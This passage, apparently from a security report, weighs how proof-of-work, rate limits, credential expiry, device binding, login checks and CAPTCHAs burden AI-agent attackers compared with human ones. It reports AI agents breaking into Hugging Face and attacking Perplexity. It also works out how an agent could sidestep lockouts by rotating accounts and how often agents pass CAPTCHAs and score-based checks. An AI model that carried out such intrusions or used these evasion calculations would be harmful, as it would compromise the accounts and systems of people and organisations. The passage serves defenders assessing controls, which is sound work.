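Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Over a full day, the limits would have stopped only 0.6% to 1.6% of customers. But people tend to send their email in one go, while a spammer's machine runs all night. Counted by the hour, the looser limit would have hindered 5% of legitimate users and the stricter one 13%. They concluded that proof-of-work needs attackers' activity to differ from honest users' by many orders of magnitude.

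By their figures, small computational charges could still work against attackers who earn little. The 2008 spam campaign that Herley used as an example earned 0.0008 cents per email. On a machine costing $1 a day, a 0.7-second puzzle would have used up all of that, provided the spammers paid for their machines. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes another way to widen the gap, by demanding the work only for messages that a spam filter already suspects. How much this helps depends on the filter's accuracy.

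### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof-of-work was never widely adopted for email, but websites have revived it as a defense against programs that collect pages for AI companies. Many of these programs get around limits on each internet address by using a very large number of addresses. monsieuricon, an administrator of kernel.org, the home of the Linux operating system, described crawlers fetching millions of items from "millions of ips" (internet addresses). The site adopted Anubis, free software that requires each new visitor's browser to solve a hash puzzle before reaching a website.

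By default, the answer must begin with four zeros in hexadecimal (base 16), which takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The visitor then gets a pass that lasts a week. Ormandy's *Anubis* (2025) estimated the cost to a crawler by treating each of the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as one protected website. A small cloud machine that Google provides for free computes about two million hashes a second, so it could earn a week's pass to all 11,508 sites in six minutes. By this estimate, the bill would not reach a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

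Defenders of Anubis object that troublesome crawlers pose as ordinary browsers and keep changing addresses, as a commenter in the forum discussion *anubis works* points out. A crawler that stays at one address can skip most of the puzzles, but an ordinary rate limit will slow it down. One that keeps changing has to solve a puzzle each time. On this view, Anubis fixes a serious weakness in per-address limits by requiring computation for each new address. The argument is sound, but the added cost is tiny. The free machine could solve the puzzles for a million new addresses in less than nine hours. At the one cent an hour that Singh and colleagues assumed for an ordinary computer, that would cost about nine cents.

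Human visitors bear a far larger burden. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimates that the default puzzle takes 1.3 milliseconds in a program built for speed and 130 in a browser, and that a person waits one to five seconds in all, including the time to load and reload the page. At two seconds each, a million puzzles a day would use up 23 years of human time every year. If a visitor's time is worth $20 an hour, two seconds cost about a cent, roughly three million times what the fast program's computing costs at the rate above. Phones and older computers take longer, and people whose text browsers or screen readers don't run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, can't get in at all. The operator's computer does little work, since it checks each answer with one hash. The burden on the operator is mostly lost or annoyed visitors, and monsieuricon, who installed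 Anubis, wrote of hating it.

Anubis did block most scraping of Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts software projects, for several months, until many crawlers could solve its puzzles, Codeberg reported in August 2025, according to Scrappey's *what is anubis firewall*. The puzzles never took much computation, so they probably worked because the crawlers couldn't run them at all until somebody rewrote the crawlers. An AI agent doesn't need to be rewritten first, and the one Zakaria was using to read a mailing list also got through. Anubis's documentation says that proof-of-work should accompany stronger checks, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

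In a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the commenter tptacek explained that computational charges work for stored passwords because a thief makes millions of wrong guesses for each right one, and so does nearly all the work. If each attempt requires extra computation *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success requires an average of *k*/*p* extra computation. If one guess in a million succeeds, the attacker does the extra computation a million times per success. A crawler gets a page with nearly every request, so it does the extra computation about once per page, as an honest visitor does.

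Online password guessing falls in between. The attacker in the earlier example makes 1,000 attempts for each account they break into. To add even $1 to the cost of each account, the service would have to charge a tenth of a cent per attempt, which is six minutes of computing at one cent an hour. Honest users would also have to spend six minutes of computing on every login.

### A charge in model tokens

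Hash puzzles add little to an AI agent's costs because they run on ordinary processors, while the agent's main expense is its language model. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, designed puzzles to increase that expense. Each puzzle gives a list of clues from fields such as physics or art history. The solver answers each clue and uses the first letters of the answers to spell a hidden word. The service can write the puzzles in advance with a cheap model and check an answer instantly, but a model has to generate many tokens to solve one.

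Solving a set of puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as making it, so the service spends at least 11 cents for every dollar an attacker spends. That ratio is modest compared with a hash puzzle, which takes 65,536 times as much work to solve as to check. An agent working through a browser passed all the puzzles in two to five minutes, and an agent connecting directly to a server took 17 seconds. People spent 11 minutes and solved only some. At $60 an hour, those 11 minutes are worth $11, so the puzzles burden people far more than agents. Kumar and colleagues sensibly suggest letting logged-in people skip the puzzles, but the service then depends on its login checks to tell people from agents.

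### When waiting costs an agent something

trackr.live, which expects throttling to strip AI agents of their speed, adds that most companies set their limits for human convenience, so there is plenty of room to tighten them, although a company's own automated accounts also behave like robots and may be the first to trip the new limits. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, stresses that an agent can try thousands of paths, several at a time, and drop the failures cheaply. If so, a delay on one path costs it very little. This is closer to Anthropic's doubts about rate limits.

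Both can be right, depending on how many targets the agent has. In this example, the agent makes 30 attempts a minute, a person makes one, and each target locks for an hour after ten failures. The agent's rate is the middle of the range that *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports for a large language model choosing each step.

| Attempts per hour | Human | AI agent |
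|---|---|---|
| One target, no lockout | 60 | 1,800 |
| One target with the lockout | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 targets with the lockout | 60 | 1,800 |

The lockout takes away nearly all of the agent's advantage when it attacks a single account, as trackr.live predicts. If the agent rotates through 1,000 accounts, each lockout expires long before it returns, so the lockouts don't slow it down. The agent still gets only ten attempts per visit to an account, so the lockout still protects anyone whose password isn't among the first guesses.

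An agent's bill needn't grow while it waits, either. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) recorded the model tokens that an agent system used on 104 hacking challenges. The tokens cost $21.38 in total, with a median of about 12 cents per challenge. An hour's wait in the middle of a challenge would have added almost nothing, provided that the program running the agent handled the wait without calling the model. If the agent called its model every minute to decide whether to try again, the hour would add 60 calls to the bill.

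Few studies have measured AI agents under rate limits. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models attack AI systems in 70 challenges, mostly ten times each, on a server that refused requests when they came too fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro was refused in 38% of its runs, about 52 times in each affected run, and succeeded in 34% of all its runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was refused in 16% and succeeded in 47%, the highest share. Llama 3.3 was refused in only 2% and never succeeded. Dawson and colleagues conclude that advanced models adapt well to limits, and agents did keep working after dozens of refusals. But better models may have been refused more often because they sent more requests, and the experiment included no runs without the limit, so it can't show how much the limit slowed the models or reduced their success.

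Investigators counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days by the agent that broke into Hugging Face, an average of one every 22 seconds. A limit of ten requests a minute would hardly have affected an agent working steadily at that pace, though it could have slowed any bursts.

An attack on the AI search company Perplexity in autumn 2026 had bursts of that kind. According to 商傳媒's *Perplexity 遭自主 AI 猛攻 13 分鐘狂炸 4.8 萬次請求成功阻斷* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the agent created 276 tasks from a single prompt in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. At the peak, Perplexity received about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or 62 a second. (ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) reports over 200 a second, which can only have been for moments.) Fourteen tasks that each made 20 to 40 decisions a minute would make at most 560 a minute between them, but the requests arrived at 3,700 a minute.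 The agent must have been launching batches of requests, as a scripted bot would, and a rate limit slows those far more than it slows the model's own decisions.

The attacker had more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 addresses. If the peak was spread evenly, each address sent 13 requests a minute, which is hard to distinguish from a busy person's use, but each account sent about 90, which is easier to identify as automated. A limit of 60 a minute per account would have slowed the burst by only a third. Perplexity says it blocked every attempt. 商傳媒 credits the company's own AI agents, which monitored its logs, and doesn't mention a rate limit.

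Whether a limit holds therefore depends largely on what another account or address costs. At 60 requests a minute, one account would need nearly eight hours to try the agent's list of about 28,000 possible entry points, but 40 accounts would need 12 minutes. If each account cost $1, the attacker would pay $40 for that speed, which is trivial if the prize is access to an expensive AI model. If all accounts less than a day old shared a single limit, the search would again take nearly eight hours however many accounts the attacker opened that day, giving the defenders a working day to notice. Genuine new customers would share that limit too, so it better suits services where few people sign up each day or where newcomers can lift the limit by proving who they are.

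## Does making credentials expire sooner hurt automated attackers or slow ones?

Rate limits and lockouts do little against an intruder who already has a working login. Expiry is meant for that case, because a stolen secret is useless to a thief once it expires. The term covers three very different practices. Many employers make staff choose a new password every few months. Engineers replace a cloud key after it leaks, which they call rotation. Many services issue access tokens that lapse within minutes or hours and replace them automatically. Researchers have measured how well password changes and key rotation work, and a short calculation gives a useful estimate for access tokens.

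### Forced password changes

A forced password change is supposed to shut out anyone who has learned the old password, so its value depends on how different the new one is. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured this at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords for each account, and recovered about 31,000 of the passwords. They then wrote a program that made small changes to an old password, such as increasing a digit, to see whether any produced a later one.

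The program found the later password on 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each, when it could guess offline. For online guessing, a shorter list of alterations worked on 17% of accounts and needed fewer than five guesses on average, so NIST's limit of 100 failed logins would not have stopped it. When the owner had altered an earlier password in a similar way, the program succeeded on 63% of accounts offline and on 39% with about four online guesses.

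Stronger passwords were not reliably safer. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by estimated password strength, 54% of the weakest fifth were broken, compared with 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest fifths. They suspect that people who have worked hard on one good password don't want to do it again.

These percentages cover the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had recovered a usable old password. If every other account had been unpredictable, the 41% would drop to about 31%. The university had no comparison group without forced changes, so the data can't show whether the policy led people to choose worse passwords.

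Even if 41% of thieves could get past a password change, it would shut out most of them, but only once it happens. A password stolen at a random point in a three-month cycle works for another 45 days on average, which is ample time for a person or a program. A thief can also try five likely alterations by hand, so the policy affects human and automated attackers almost equally. Most of the burden falls on the staff. If 10,000 employees each spend five minutes on a new password four times a year, their employer loses more than 3,300 working hours a year.

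NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, the part of its guidelines that covers logins, now prohibits services from requiring routine password changes. An earlier version only advised against requiring them. Services must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password, as TechSpot reported of the 2024 draft. This takes time only from the affected users, and it locks the thief out as soon as the service notices the theft instead of at the next scheduled change.

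### How quickly attackers use leaked keys

An access key is a long random string that a program uses to log in to a cloud service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nobody has to remember it, so its replacement can be just as random, and the old key gives no clue to the new one. Rotating the key therefore shuts out a thief who hasn't used it yet.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers left AWS keys on a fake AI application server for five days. In six of seven cases, somebody used a key roughly 30 to 105 seconds after an attacker read it. The seventh took 37 minutes, perhaps because the stolen key had to wait in a queue. One scanner tried 1,139 file locations in 19 seconds, and a different computer was using the key it found less than 50 seconds after the scanner read it. These were ordinary scripts, so attackers did not need AI agents to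 be this fast. AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after an event, so a defender relying on them would usually see the first use of a key several minutes late.

Seven cases are not many, but other tests suggest the same thing. Researchers at Codatus put AWS keys in 75 private code repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports that nobody found the keys for about six minutes. In a test by Clutch Security, how soon attackers used a key depended heavily on where it was posted. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), they used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub, two popular sites for sharing software, within minutes. Keys on Pastebin went unused for several hours, and keys on GitLab, Reddit and Stack Overflow for one to five days. Nobody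 used those on npm, a library of JavaScript packages.

Some of these first uses were probably harmless. When an author at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys on GitHub, testing began within minutes, but nearly all the tests came from a single company. Real attacks can be fast too, though. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found keys in a public storage folder and had full administrative control of the account in under ten minutes.

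Attackers will usually get to a key leaked on GitHub before an owner who takes an hour to replace it. Automatic revocation might be fast enough. In the Codatus test, disabling each key within five minutes of exposure would have kept out the first visitors. Google and Microsoft already disable some leaked keys automatically or warn their owners. AWS restricts a leaked key so that it can't create certain resources, but Clutch found that attackers could still log in with such keys, look around and gain further permissions.

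### How long leaked keys keep working

Most owners seem never to revoke a leaked secret, such as a password or key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports 28.6 million new ones in public GitHub code during 2025. The company also retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% did a year later. The share was 77% for secrets found during 2025. Owners who do revoke a leaked secret therefore seem to do so mostly within the first year.

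Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports an even higher share for AWS, where 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked when the company retested them in August 2026. Truffle Security sells a similar product, and both companies gain from making the problem look large. But an academic study, *Keys on Doormats* by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), found similar neglect. It searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials, which had been visible for 12 months on average.

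Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, half of the exposed credentials had disappeared from the websites, but owners had revoked only 26% of those the researchers could still test. After about six months, 56% still worked. Deleting a key from a page doesn't disable copies that someone has already made. In the CyberDesserts test, attackers were still trying one key at least 17 hours after the researchers had taken the fake server down.

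GitGuardian's explanation is that rotating keys tends to break things. Teams copy one key into build systems, stored software images and other people's projects, and if they miss a copy, whatever depends on it stops working, so doing nothing feels safer. Owners can also rotate too few credentials. The security company Aqua revoked the credentials it knew attackers had taken in March 2026. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* (2026) reports that three weeks later a service account that nobody had counted as compromised touched 43 code repositories in another organization.

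A key that works for years is equally useful to fast and slow attackers. Of the 2,903 working keys whose creation date Truffle Security could read, half were more than five years old and only 25 were less than 30 days old. A 30-day limit would therefore have disabled more than 99% of them. It would have prevented anyone, human or machine, from using an old key found in an archive, but it would not have stopped the scripts that used CyberDesserts' keys within two minutes.

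Automated attackers may gain the most from that archive. The typical leaked key is worth little, and the median account that Truffle Security could examine had spent three cents in the previous month. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. A person wouldn't check thousands of abandoned accounts to find those 768, but Truffle Security did it with a few automated queries per key. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the share of AWS users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

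### Access tokens that lapse within minutes or hours

Suppose that an access token lasts for a time *L* and a thief steals it at a random moment. Its remaining life is then equally likely to be anything between zero and *L*. If the thief needs a time *d* before using it, the chance that it still works is

1 − *d*/*L*

and zero if *d* is longer than *L*. The table applies this to an AI agent that needs one minute, a person who needs 30 minutes, and somebody who buys the stolen token two days later. The first row uses 90 days, a common lifetime for passwords and keys under a rotation policy.

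| Lifetime | AI agent (1 minute) | Person (30 minutes) | Buyer (2 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 99.8% | 94% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Making credentials expire sooner hurts attackers who are slow to use them, whether or not they are automated. Cutting the lifetime from 90 days to eight hours stops the buyer and hardly affects anyone else. Cutting it to five minutes also stops the person, but the agent still succeeds four times in five. In the earlier invented example, an attempt cost a person $10 and an agent $0.50. If every attempt meant using one stolen token, a one-hour lifetime would double the person's cost per success to $20 and add less than a cent to the agent's. The differential burden, as defined here, is negative because the control hurts human attackers more.

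The one-minute figure is realistic. With the delays that CyberDesserts measured, the six fast attackers would have had a 65% to 90% chance of using a five-minute token and a 97% to 99% chance of using a one-hour token. The attacker who took 37 minutes would have had no chance with the five-minute token and a 38% chance with the one-hour token.

Cutting the agent's chance to 50% would require a token that lasts only two minutes, or 12 seconds if the agent were ten times as fast. A program would have to renew a two-minute token 720 times a day instead of 24. Computers can do that, but any renewal could fail, and no employee would put up with logging in that often.

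The calculation assumes that theft happens at a random moment, which favors the defender. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that malware can also wait on a computer until the user logs in. It then gets a token with nearly its full lifetime left, which will work for any attacker who needs less time than *L*. The agent's chance with a five-minute token rises from 80% to 100%, and the person's chance with a one-hour token from 50% to 100%.

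A thief may also need the token only once. If a token lets its holder create new accounts, a minute is enough to create one that doesn't expire, and the short lifetime achieves nothing. This is presumably why Anthropic recommends tokens that are both short-lived and "narrowly-scoped", meaning each one permits only the few actions its owner needs. Narrow permissions limit even a thief who acts before the token expires.

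### When the attacker has to steal again

Expiry does burden an agent that needs access for longer than one token lasts. On average, each theft yields

(*L* − *d*)² / 2*L*

minutes of use, counting the thefts that fail. With a one-hour token, the agent gets 29 minutes per theft and the person 7.5. With a five-minute token, the agent gets only 1.6.

As a made-up example, suppose an intrusion needs eight hours of access in total and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each credential theft.

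| Token lifetime | Attacker | Thefts needed | Chance that no theft is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | AI agent | 17 | 84% |
| 1 hour | Person | 64 | 53% |
| 5 minutes | AI agent | 300 | 5% |

The person can't use a five-minute token at all. For the agent, shortening the lifetime from an hour to five minutes turns a likely success into a likely failure, although each token still works 80% of the time. The protection comes from making the agent steal tokens repeatedly, so it disappears if nobody is watching. Lohn's delay strategy also depends on someone watching.

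An agent that works faster also needs fewer tokens. If it finished the eight hours of work in 48 minutes, it would need about 30 five-minute tokens and would go unnoticed 74% of the time. The example also treats each theft as a separate chance to notice, which is optimistic. If malware on a computer copies every new token in the same quiet way, a defender who missed the first theft may well miss the other 299.

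### Binding the credential to a device

Short-lived tokens are often renewed with a longer-lived secret stored on the same computer. A thief who copies that secret can keep obtaining new tokens from anywhere, even if each one expires after five minutes. Device-bound credentials prevent this by making the renewal secret impossible to copy.

The most widely available example protects web browsers. After a login, a website recognizes the user by a session cookie, a small file that works like an access token. Feisty Duck's *Google Debuts Device-Bound Session Credentials Against Session Hijacking* notes that a stolen password may be useless against an account with a second login check, while a stolen session works immediately because the login is already over. Passkeys, login secrets that a device holds in place of a password, also protect the login but not necessarily the session that follows.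 Cookies often last a long time, and thieves bundle and sell them, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026).

Google's Device Bound Session Credentials, available in its Chrome browser for Windows since April 2026, work in three steps:

1. At login, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of matching keys, one public and one private. The private key cannot leave the chip.
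2. The website gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser has to prove that it still has access to the private key before the website issues another.

A thief can still copy the cookie, and the formula above gives the chance that it will work. If the cookie lasts ten minutes, an agent that needs one minute has a 90% chance of using it. But the copy then expires within nine minutes, and the thief can't renew it on another machine, so somebody who buys it two days later can't use it. An agent that wants more time has to go back to the victim's computer and steal a new cookie each time one expires, even if the session itself lasts for weeks.

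Google tried for more than a decade to tie sessions to devices or connections before this version, and Feisty Duck notes that the earlier attempts failed. There is still little evidence that this one works. VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions* reports Google's statement that session theft fell significantly during a year of trials, but gives no figure. The protection also works only on websites that support the renewal step. Google turned it on by default in May 2026 for customers of Workspace, its office software, who use Chrome on Windows.

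Binding doesn't help much while the attacker controls the device. The chip keeps the private key from leaving, but it will still sign for software running on the same computer, so malware there can act through the victim's own session. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) claims only that the feature "reduces the risk of session theft" when malware is present. The attacker does have to keep malware running on that computer, while it is switched on, instead of copying a file once and leaving. This burdens a person more, because a person can operate only a few computers at a time, while an automated attacker could run on thousands at once, though it risks discovery on each. Binding most clearly hurts people who trade in copied cookies, whether they use them by hand or with software.

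US guidelines have also moved toward judging a secret by whether it can be copied. NIST's *Change Log* records that the highest of NIST's three login security levels used to require a hardware device and now requires a secret that nobody can export. Anthropic goes further and recommends letting only verified company devices reach sensitive systems, so that a stolen credential is never enough by itself. It recommends the same for connections between servers, which have no user to ask for a second check.

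An intruder who controls a server, like one who controls a laptop, can use whatever the machine is entitled to use. The agent that broke into Hugging Face stole credentials from a machine it had taken over and reused them to reach other systems. GitGuardian (2026) observes that the published accounts leave out how long those credentials lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether a shorter lifetime would have stopped the agent. If the credentials had been bound to the machine they were stolen from, the agent would have had to work through that machine, but it could still have reached anything the machine had permission to open.

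## Can interactive verification still stop automated attackers?

An attacker who has a password but no live session still has to log in, and many services then require something more, such as a code or a tap on the owner's phone. The clearest comparison of how these checks affect bots and human attackers comes from researchers at Google and New York University. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined attempts to hijack real Google accounts between February and May 2018. It covered 300,000 login attempts by bots, 50,867 checks shown to phishers with stolen passwords, and 453 checks shown to attackers targeting 214 specific people.

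When a login looked suspicious, Google showed the strongest check that the account's real owner should have been able to pass. The table gives the share of attempts each check stopped. An attempt counted as stopped if the attacker answered wrongly, gave up or asked for a different check.

| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | Both attempts |
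| Tap on a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Code sent to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | – |
| Code texted to any phone | 100% | 45% | – |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming a usual login location | 100% | 10% | – |

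Some of these figures are based on very few attempts. The margin of error for security keys is 25 points against bots and 28 against phishers, and the targeted figures in the bottom rows are nearly as uncertain.

The bots failed because they had little besides lists of stolen passwords. They couldn't read a code on someone's phone, and they apparently had no phone numbers of their own to receive one. They did pass 27% of the checks that required the backup email address, probably because leaked databases contain billions of addresses. Phishers did much better on questions because they could ask the victim the same questions. Even so, 78% of their answers to security questions were wrong, presumably because the victims had forgotten the answers.

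In 2018, a texted code burdened bots much more than targeted attackers. It stopped every bot in the sample but let through 24% of the attempts by targeted attackers. Doerfler and colleagues warned that they had probably underestimated the bots' ability to pass the check. Their sample contained only bots that Google had detected, and some of those may only have been testing whether a password worked, which they could do without passing the check.

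The researchers thought targeted attackers did better because they had more sophisticated tools and more time for each victim. AI agents make both easier to get, so the column for targeted attackers is probably a better guide to AI agents than the column for bots.

### Codes and prompts since 2018

A correct code shows only that somebody read it, so attackers can get past this check with real-time phishing, in which a fake login page passes on whatever the victim types while it is still valid. Phishers were already doing this in 2018, when they got past 4% of texted codes and 1% of phone prompts. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts did better because they show the location and type of device that is trying to log in, which can alert the owner to a suspicious login. Criminals have since begun renting out ready-made kits for real-time phishing, so the 2018 figures now seem too low.

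Shortening a code's life does little against such a kit. Texted codes could last for hours or days, while codes from an app change every 30 to 60 seconds. That is little time for a person copying them by hand but ample for a program, so expiry again hinders manual attackers more than automated ones. Better wording may help more. In an experiment the researchers cite, half of the participants gave a code to someone who asked for it, but only 8% did when the text message carried a clearer warning.

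Login prompts are vulnerable in a different way because an attacker can send them repeatedly. In September 2022, an intruder got into Uber's systems after a contractor rejected several login requests and then accepted one. If an account owner accepted 1% of unexpected prompts, and each decision were independent, an attacker who sent 50 would have a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted. A limit of three prompts would reduce that to 3%. A rate limit clearly works here because sending prompts to other people doesn't help the attacker get into this account.

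Anthropic lists SMS codes among the controls that only add friction, and hardware-bound credentials among those that remain effective. Google's figures fit this ranking, although the evidence for hardware keys is limited.

### The price of a solved puzzle

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Attackers have long paid people to solve them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) bought solutions from eight services over about five months. Half of the answers came back within 14 seconds, and most services got 86% to 89% right. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents. Someone solving a puzzle every 14 seconds without a break would earn 13 to 19 cents an hour at that rate.

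Writing software to solve the puzzles made little sense at those wages. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program that was right 30% of the time would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand solved, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

These wages limit what a puzzle can cost an attacker, because however hard it is for software, the attacker can hire a person to solve it. Puzzles that take people longer cost more, though not by much. When Microsoft introduced one that involved telling cats from dogs, a service began selling solutions within five weeks, at $4 per thousand instead of its usual $2.

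Motoyama and colleagues still thought puzzles were useful as a small charge on attackers. They estimated that, at $1 per thousand puzzles, a spammer must send about 100 messages from a new email account to earn back the cost of its puzzle, so the spam is unprofitable if the email provider closes the account sooner. They recommended using puzzles as a cheap first check and adding more expensive checks at the point where an attacker would otherwise start to make money.

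Sixteen years later, attackers pay less to get past these checks. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven solving services, whose listed prices ran from 10 cents to $5 per thousand solves. The researchers used websites they controlled and made 100 attempts with each service on each kind of check it supported. The services always passed Google's puzzles and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which examines the browser. The exception was the harder setting of hCaptcha, another puzzle provider. Only two services attempted it, and one succeeded 58% of the time while the other always did.

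That matters most for credential stuffing, which needs a huge number of logins. Ousat and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that credential stuffing made up 19% of daily login attempts in the company login systems Verizon studied. They also cite Kasada, a bot-detection vendor that infiltrated 22 groups of attackers. Kasada reports that 65% of attacks used solving services and internet connections rented from households, and that 85% of the targeted organizations already had bot detection.

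If one login in a thousand succeeds, as in the earlier password example, a puzzle at every login adds between 10 cents and $5 to the cost of each hijacked account. That might deter someone who resells streaming accounts, but not someone looking for a way into a company.

AI agents can also solve puzzles, but in published tests they have not been cheaper than the solving services. *Robot Visions* cites an AI solver built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that passed 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types at 2.4 cents per attempt. That is about 4 cents per success, eight times the highest price the services list. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best model averaged 90% and the weakest 9%.

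A stricter version of eight of the puzzles accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it looked like genuine solving. The model that had led with 88% on those eight fell to 24%, and the best score by any model was 45%. Stronger models released since then probably do better. Stricter checking also does nothing against hired human solvers, because their mouse movements are human.

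### Checks without a puzzle

Many websites no longer show most visitors a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 instead scores each visit between 0 and 1, based on the browser and the visitor's behavior, and by default a website accepts scores above 0.5. Ousat and colleagues searched about 350,000 popular sites for four major products and found them on 35,786, two-thirds of which used reCAPTCHA v3.

The solving services did much worse here. Three of the seven never reached 0.5, the best did so 63% of the time, and the average was 23%. But the best service charged at most $3 per thousand, so even if it also charged for failures, a success cost at most about half a cent. A low success rate protects a website only if failures have consequences, such as a stronger check on the next attempt.

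Whether AI agents passed the score-based check depended on the browser's account and history. Ousat and colleagues had four agents log in 20 times with each of several browser setups. The check refused every attempt from a fresh browser or one signed in to a newly created Google account. When the browser had an ordinary person's long-used account and history, the check accepted at least 18 of 20 attempts from every agent, and the rest failed because the agent made a mistake elsewhere in the task.

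In a further test, they ran two agents with four language models each, 100 times per combination. Every completed login scored at least 0.9. The agents completed between 55% and 99% of the logins, so their difficulty was filling in the form. Perplexity's Comet browser, one of six products in a separate test, refused to log in because its safety rules discouraged doing so.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only one trusted account, after which the score-based check adds no measurable cost to each attempt. Their conclusion is convincing for the hundreds of attempts they made, but a real credential stuffing campaign makes millions, and an account that logged in to a shop a million times would not look like a real person's. Suppose a trusted account costs $10. If Google stopped trusting it after 1,000 logins, the check would add a cent to each login, which is more than a puzzle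 adds. If it lasted for 100,000 logins, the check would add a hundredth of a cent. People outside Google can't easily tell which figure is closer.

### Checks that require something scarce

Puzzles became cheap to solve because they require only a few seconds of anybody's attention, which attackers can buy in bulk. Other checks require things that are harder to buy.

| Check | What the attacker must obtain | When the attacker pays again |
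|---|---|---|
| Code sent to any phone | A throwaway number | For each new account |
| Scan of a QR code | An approved phone and someone to hold it | For each scan, though the phone is reusable |
| Passkey or hardware key | The owner's device, or control of it | For each victim |
| Call back to a known contact | The contact's phone line or cooperation | For each request |
| Proof of identity | A convincing document, often with a matching face | For each identity, perhaps not for each service |

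Phone numbers used to be scarce for attackers. In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, had become hard to find at any price after Google began sending codes to the phones of suspicious new users. The bots in Google's 2018 sample also had no phone numbers.

A market for verifying fake accounts has since developed, and the University of Cambridge now publishes daily prices for more than 500 platforms. The phone numbers used typically cost less than 30 cents each, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages of 8 cents for Facebook and 12 cents for Amazon.

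Ten cents is still 20 times the highest listed price for a puzzle, and the attacker pays it for every account. That comes to $100,000 for a million fake accounts, but it would have been only about $4 for the 40 or so accounts used against Perplexity.

Google has since tried to use phones as the scarce resource that limits automated attackers. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a check in which suspicious visitors scan a QR code with their phones. Zhen, a Google manager, writes that it should make automated fraud "economically unviable" but gives no figures. According to Google Cloud's instructions, the check requires an Android phone with Google's own software or an iPhone with a fairly recent version of iOS.

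Hired solvers have phones too, and scanning a code probably takes them no longer than solving a puzzle. The cost therefore depends on how many scans Google accepts from one phone. If a phone costs $50 and can scan without limit, it adds almost nothing to the cost of a million checks. If Google limits each phone to ten scans a day, an attacker who wanted a million checks within ten days would need 10,000 phones, which would cost $500,000.

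Hardware keys and passkeys are different because the attacker needs the one registered to the account. The device signs in only to the website it registered with, so a fake login page gets nothing it can pass on to the real one. An attacker with a thousand stolen passwords would also need a thousand keys held by different people, and an AI agent can't get those any more easily than a person can. As with device-bound credentials, the protection is much weaker once an attacker controls the victim's computer.

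The weak point is usually how the service handles a lost key. If it accepts a texted code instead, an attacker can claim to have lost the key and then needs only the code. Google's rules in 2018 tried to prevent this by not letting someone who failed a check switch to a weaker kind, even though this sometimes locked out the real owner for a while. Passkeys that sync between a person's devices raise a similar problem, because they are only as safe as the account that syncs them.

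A callback means phoning a person on a number the organization already has before acting on a request, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. Cloned voices have made incoming calls much less trustworthy. In February 2024 Hong Kong police said an employee had paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of several colleagues. The employer later turned out to be Arup, an engineering company.

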